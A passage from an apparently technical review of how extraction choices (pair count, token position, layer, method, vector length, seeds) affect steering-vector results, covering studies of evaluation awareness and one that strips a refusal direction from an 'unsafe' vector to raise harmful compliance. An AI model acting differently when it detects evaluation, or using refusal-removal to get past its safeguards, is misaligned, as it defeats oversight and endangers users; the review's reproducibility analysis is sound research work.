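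Noël attributes the opposite signs to the framing, calling them "a wrapper effect". The 36 framings show that this could happen. But the published studies didn't choose among those framings, and they shared a contrast set, so the choice of models, the system message and the swapped axes are at least as plausible explanations. Running the 203 pairs on both sets of models with the same system message, token filter and layer search could distinguish between these explanations.

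Noël's paper is a single-author preprint, and its main figures come from four models in one family. Noël had a grant from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and used the company's AI research agent throughout the analysis. The code is public, and the paper discloses several false starts, including a threshold that Noël changed after seeing the result and later dropped. Noël contacted both groups about the swapped axes, but neither seems to have published a reply.

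*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an August 2026 study of six open-weight models from four families, still cites Chaudhary's team for the claim that evaluation awareness appears to scale with model size. Its own, more modest finding is that in all six models, a classifier trained on the residual stream could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

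## Experiments that change one extraction choice at a time

The two evaluation-awareness studies used different models, and perhaps also a different system message and data file layout, so we can't tell from their results alone which difference mattered. Other studies have changed one choice while holding most of the rest fixed. They measure different outcomes, from answers to multiple-choice questions to whether a specially trained model can detect the vector, so we can't rank the choices by the size of their effects. It is easier to separate choices that change the vector's direction from those that change only its length. A second team can correct a difference in length, but not a wrong direction, by adjusting the steering strength.

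### Number of pairs

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) applied contrastive activation addition to the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct. They made vectors for personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as power-seeking. They mainly measured how much the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model chose the answer that fits the trait changed.

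Vectors from 160 pairs performed almost identically to vectors from about 800. To find where the improvement levelled off, the team tried 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on up to 89 pairs. The paper gives that point as around 80 pairs in its abstract and around 100 in its main text.

They also measured side effects at a strength of 2. The table gives the percentage change in MMLU scores compared with the unsteered model.

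| Pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 21 | 55 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7 | −8.9 | −4.8 | +3.2 | +2.1 | +3.2 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0 | −31.6 | −17.3 | −9.0 | −13.8 | −7.4 | −8.4 |

On this measure, five pairs did about as well as 89 in both models. The larger model lost more throughout, although Hao and colleagues conclude from the coherence of its free-text answers that larger models resist damage better. The comparison isn't fair either way, because a strength of 2 multiplies vectors that may have very different lengths in the two models.

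A simple calculation explains why the gains fade. Suppose each pair's difference is $d_k = m + e_k$, where $m$ is the difference that an unlimited supply of pairs would give and $e_k$ is peculiar to that pair. If the $e_k$ are independent and average zero, they gradually cancel. When a single pair typically has a cosine of $c$ with $m$, the vector from $N$ pairs has a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1/c^2 - 1)/N}}.$$

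The leftover noise also makes the vector longer than $m$, by the reciprocal of that number.

| Pairs | Cosine with $m$ / relative length, if $c = 0.5$ | The same, if $c = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 2.00 | 0.20 / 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.79 / 1.26 | 0.42 / 2.41 |
| 20 | 0.93 / 1.07 | 0.67 / 1.48 |
| 80 | 0.98 / 1.02 | 0.88 / 1.14 |
| 800 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.01 |

The number of pairs therefore changes both the vector's direction and its length. The formula Hao's team gives doesn't rescale the vectors, so a vector from one pair probably added much more to the activations than one from 89 pairs at the same strength. Some of the 60 per cent loss may come from that extra length.

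If the pairs agree poorly, as in the last column, a vector from 80 of them is still about 29 degrees from $m$, so 80 pairs is also not a general rule. The agreement among pairs that Braun measured is a better guide to whether a dataset is large enough.

Even a precise vector can fail on different kinds of questions. The vectors made from multiple-choice data had no obvious effect on either model's behaviour on 540 new questions that resembled everyday use.

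### Read position

The closing parenthesis in "(A)" causes minor but recurring confusion about which token to read. Panickssery and colleagues read the activation at the letter. Hao's team followed their method but appended the letter with both parentheses and read the activation at the last token, which is the closing parenthesis unless a template adds something after it.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, made evaluation-awareness vectors for six models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using contrast questions published by Nguyen's team. They deliberately extracted the vectors at the closing parenthesis. A fixed index often landed on padding or the end-of-sequence token, so they set the index separately for each model. The parenthesis was the third token from the end in the three Gemma 3 models and Llama 3 8B, and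 the second from the end in both Phi-3 models. Using the Phi-3 index on Gemma 3 would therefore read the token after the parenthesis.

They don't compare the vectors from before and after the correction, so the size of the error is unknown. The error may not have ruined the vectors, because the two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer letter and usually have the same number of tokens, so a wrong index picks the same kind of token in both. Attention also carries information about the letter forward to later tokens. The script would therefore return a plausible vector taken a token or two after the answer letter, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

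### Layer

Singh and Chaudhary tested each layer's vector on 200 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, and their results suggest how much an error of one layer can matter. In Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.75 at layer 13 and 0.72 at layer 15, but 0.44 at layers 12 and 14. Chance variation with 200 prompts is only about 0.04. Two libraries that number layers differently could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model represents the concept.

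The published table may lead readers to make such an error, because its headings for Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium are probably swapped. The column headed Gemma 3 12B, which peaks at 0.79 at layer 16, has 40 entries, as many as Phi-3 Medium has layers. The column headed Phi-3 Medium has 47 entries, which fits Gemma 3 12B's 48 layers much better.

Hao's team found that steering worked best at layer 15 in the 8B model and layer 29 in the 70B model, at strengths of 1 and −1. These layers are about 47 and 36 per cent of the way through their models. Using the smaller model's relative depth in the larger one would have meant choosing layer 38.

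Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, varied the layer for a different purpose. They fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations and to name the concept, training on 500 concepts and testing on 121 others. They normally added the vector about two-thirds of the way through the model, but also tried three other depths. The paper reports its Gemma 2 9B results twice.

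| Depth | Gemma 2 9B, appendix | Gemma 2 9B, main text | Llama 3 8B, main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% | 44% | 35% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% | 35% |
| 67% | 91% | 95% | 88% |
| 83% | 87% | 100% | 77% |

These are the percentages of steered trials in which the fine-tuned model reported an injection. They don't measure how well the vector steers, so a layer where a trained detector succeeds could still be a poor place to change what the model writes. The detector is also rather different from the model users would download, since the training cut Gemma's MMLU score from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent.

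The two Gemma columns may come from different experiments. For the main-text figures, the team trained and tested a detector at each depth, but in the appendix they mention only injecting at each depth and may have used a single detector. The 44 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. According to a note below it, the model claimed to detect a vector whether or not there was one, which should have produced a rate near 100 per cent.

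Differences of a few points between the deeper layers mean little, because the paper's figures for Gemma's default setting range from 84 to 95 per cent. The failure at 25 per cent depth is much larger than that range, and so is Llama's failure at 50 per cent depth. The Llama result contradicts the paper's claim that detection is reliable from the middle of the network onwards.

The choice of layer can also change what a vector appears to represent. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) subtracted average activations for safe answers from those for unsafe answers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used the resulting vector to steer the model on 128 ordinary instructions, had a language model name the concept that steering had added to each answer, and measured how similar those names were. The average similarity was 0.504 at layer 13 and 0.241 at layer 20.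 The "unsafe" vector was largely about cyberattacks at layer 13, while the same data and formula gave a much broader mixture of concepts at layer 20.

### Extraction method at matched length

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their detectors on difference-in-means vectors, then tested the Gemma detector on vectors from other methods. They scaled all the vectors to the same average length so that only direction could affect the result. The angles below follow from the cosines in the paper.

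| Method | Cosine with difference in means | Angle | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.000 | 0° | 89% |
| Geometric median | 0.937 | 20° | 96% |
| Difference between k-means centres | 0.913 | 24° | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 31° | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | 37° | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 46° | 64% |
| PCA | 0.287 | 73° | 1% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.287 | 73° | 3% |
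| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.241 | 76° | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 90° | 0% |

The geometric median is an average that outliers affect less, and k-means sorts points into clusters. The next three methods are linear probes.

Directions up to 37 degrees from the original were detected as often as the original, and those more than 70 degrees away were almost never detected. A detector trained on PCA vectors might well show the opposite pattern, so the last column doesn't show that PCA vectors steer badly. The cosines are more useful for reproduction, because they show that "we extracted a concept vector" can describe directions more than 70 degrees apart in the same model.

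Differences in the prompts may partly account for these angles. The difference in means used one prompt for each concept, "Tell me about" followed by the word, while the probes and the variance-based methods such as PCA used 17, including requests for a definition and a short story. Fonseca Rivera and Africa could have separated the effect of the prompts from that of the method by also calculating the difference in means from all 17.

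Centring may explain the low PCA cosine. The paper describes PCA on concept activations "centered on baseline", but a standard PCA routine would centre them again and probably remove the concept itself, as in AxBench.

Hiramatsu's team changed direction at fixed length in a different way, by removing one component. Their unsafe vectors turned out to contain directions that made the models refuse. If $v$ is the unsafe vector and $r$ is a refusal direction, both of length 1, the edited vector is

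$$v' = v - (v \cdot r)\,r,$$

which they then rescaled to the length of the original. They measured the result with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how far a model complies with harmful requests.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Unsafe vector | Refusal component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
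| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Removing the component raised the score about sixfold in Qwen at layer 13, with no change in length, but did almost nothing in Llama at layer 23. A team that tested only the original vectors would have concluded in three cases out of four that there was no unsafe direction, because the averages had mixed that direction with another that cancelled its effect.

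### Changing only the length

A vector's length alone can affect results as much as a change of method. Fonseca Rivera and Africa kept the original length of each difference-in-means vector. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was 0 per cent at strength 0.5, 56 per cent at strength 1 and 94 per cent at strength 2. A second team using vectors half as long would get 56 per cent at strength 2, and with vectors a quarter as long it would get 0 per cent. The team could recover the original figure by increasing the strength, which would not work for the PCA result.

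A longer vector also turns the activation further. Suppose an activation has length 5 and is at a right angle to the concept direction. Adding a vector of length 4.9 along that direction raises the activation's cosine with it from 0 to 0.7. If the activation has length 50, the same addition raises the cosine to only about 0.1. The same steering strength can therefore have different effects on activations of different lengths.

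*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* measures this variation three-quarters of the way through each of seven models. The table gives the standard deviation of the length as a percentage of the average length for four of these models.

| Model | Generated tokens | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 89.6 | 8.8 | 126.1 |
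| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.5 | 8.0 | 140.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 21.1 | 52.7 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.0 | 7.2 | 478.8 |

The unusual first token accounts for most of the variation across whole prompts. Generated tokens vary more in the base model than in the chat models, so a fixed steering strength would have a very uneven effect on the base model.

Gemma's figure for the last prompt token also matters for extraction. It ranged from 17 per cent on biomedical questions to 88 per cent on scientific papers. A plain average gives more weight to prompts with longer activation vectors. Scaling every activation to length 1 before averaging would weight the prompts equally and could change the direction of the resulting vector, whereas scaling the finished vector changes only its length.

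The same paper tests whether the length of the steered activation matters once its direction is fixed. With the cosine set to 0.7, making the activation 20 per cent longer than the original improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. (Lower perplexity is better, because it means the model gives ordinary text a higher probability.) Across all lengths tested, from 10 per cent shorter to 20 per cent longer, scores on the target concept stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. In these tests, direction largely determined how strongly the concept appeared, and length affected fluency. Reporting only a trait score could therefore hide a difference between two implementations.

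### One layer or all of them

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, used steering to make examples of unfaithful, toxic, hallucinated and sycophantic answers. They then trained a classifier on these examples and measured its AUROC on real answers. This tests a vector indirectly, because the classifier needs examples that are varied and coherent and that also show the concept.

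For unfaithfulness in OLMo-2-7B, they compared steering at every layer with steering at one, using difference-in-means vectors of length 1. The two approaches did about equally well at their best, with an AUROC of 0.697 for all layers at a strength of 0.7 and 0.692 for layer 6 alone at a strength of 9. If the directions at all 32 layers were identical, a strength of 0.7 would add up to 22.4, so the total additions are much closer than the two strengths are.

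It is less clear how often each approach succeeded. Deshpande and colleagues report that steering one layer beat a prompting baseline in 12 of 24 runs and that steering all layers did so in 12 of 28. Elsewhere, the paper gives the all-layer figure for this concept as 19, apparently also out of 28.

When steering uses several layers, scaling each layer's vector to length 1 can change the direction of their sum, because it changes how much each layer contributes. Suppose two layers have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3). Unscaled, they add up to (1, 3). Scaled to length 1 first, they add up to (1, 1), which is about 27 degrees away. Multiplying both vectors by the same strength can't undo this change, so a report on multi-layer steering should include the length of the vector at every layer.

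### Random seeds

Fonseca Rivera and Africa repeated their main experiment with five random seeds, and Gemma's detection rate varied by only 0.4 percentage points. The seeds changed the fine-tuning, but they computed the concept vectors once and reused them in every run, so the small spread is not evidence that extraction is stable.

Whether a random seed can affect the vector depends on the extraction method. Deshpande's team paired positive and negative examples at random and made each vector from 128 pairs. Reshuffling the pairs would change the result of PCA on pair differences, but the difference in means depends only on which examples are chosen.

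Hiramatsu's method for splitting a vector into components is also sensitive to how the data is batched. The code matches each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch, and it can use a negative activation more than once. A seed that changes the batches can therefore change the matches and even the average difference. Giving the seed isn't enough to reproduce a result unless the batch size and the order of the data are also the same.

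### Fourteen settings, most of them fixed

Deshpande's team catalogued 14 settings for steering a model, covering how to construct pairs, calculate the vector and intervene. They varied the strength, the model, the extraction method and whether to steer one layer or all. They call the rest "the remaining twelve", but varying four of the 14 would leave ten, so the count is correct only if two of the four are not in the catalogue.

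They held fixed the number of pairs, the read position (the final input token) and the injection position (the last token on each pass through the model), among other choices. They acknowledge that other values might change their findings and that they didn't measure by how much. Even with those choices fixed, only 29 of the 112 main runs beat the prompting baseline, so a team that tried a single combination would probably have picked one that didn't.

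The experiments described here also do not vary the chat template, numerical precision or software version, and none of them runs the same pairs through two libraries. These choices could matter, since changing the template alone considerably altered GPT-OSS-20B's evaluation-awareness score, and Noël found large differences between programs that all fitted the same description.

A direct comparison of libraries would need one model and one fixed set of preformatted prompts. A researcher could run them through steering-vectors, repeng and AI Steerability 360, first with each library's default settings and then with the layer, token and formula matched as closely as possible. The cosine similarities between the vectors from the first run would measure the effect of the defaults. If the vectors still disagreed in the second run, the cause would have to be in the code, and the researcher could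 find it by comparing the activations recorded before any averaging or PCA.
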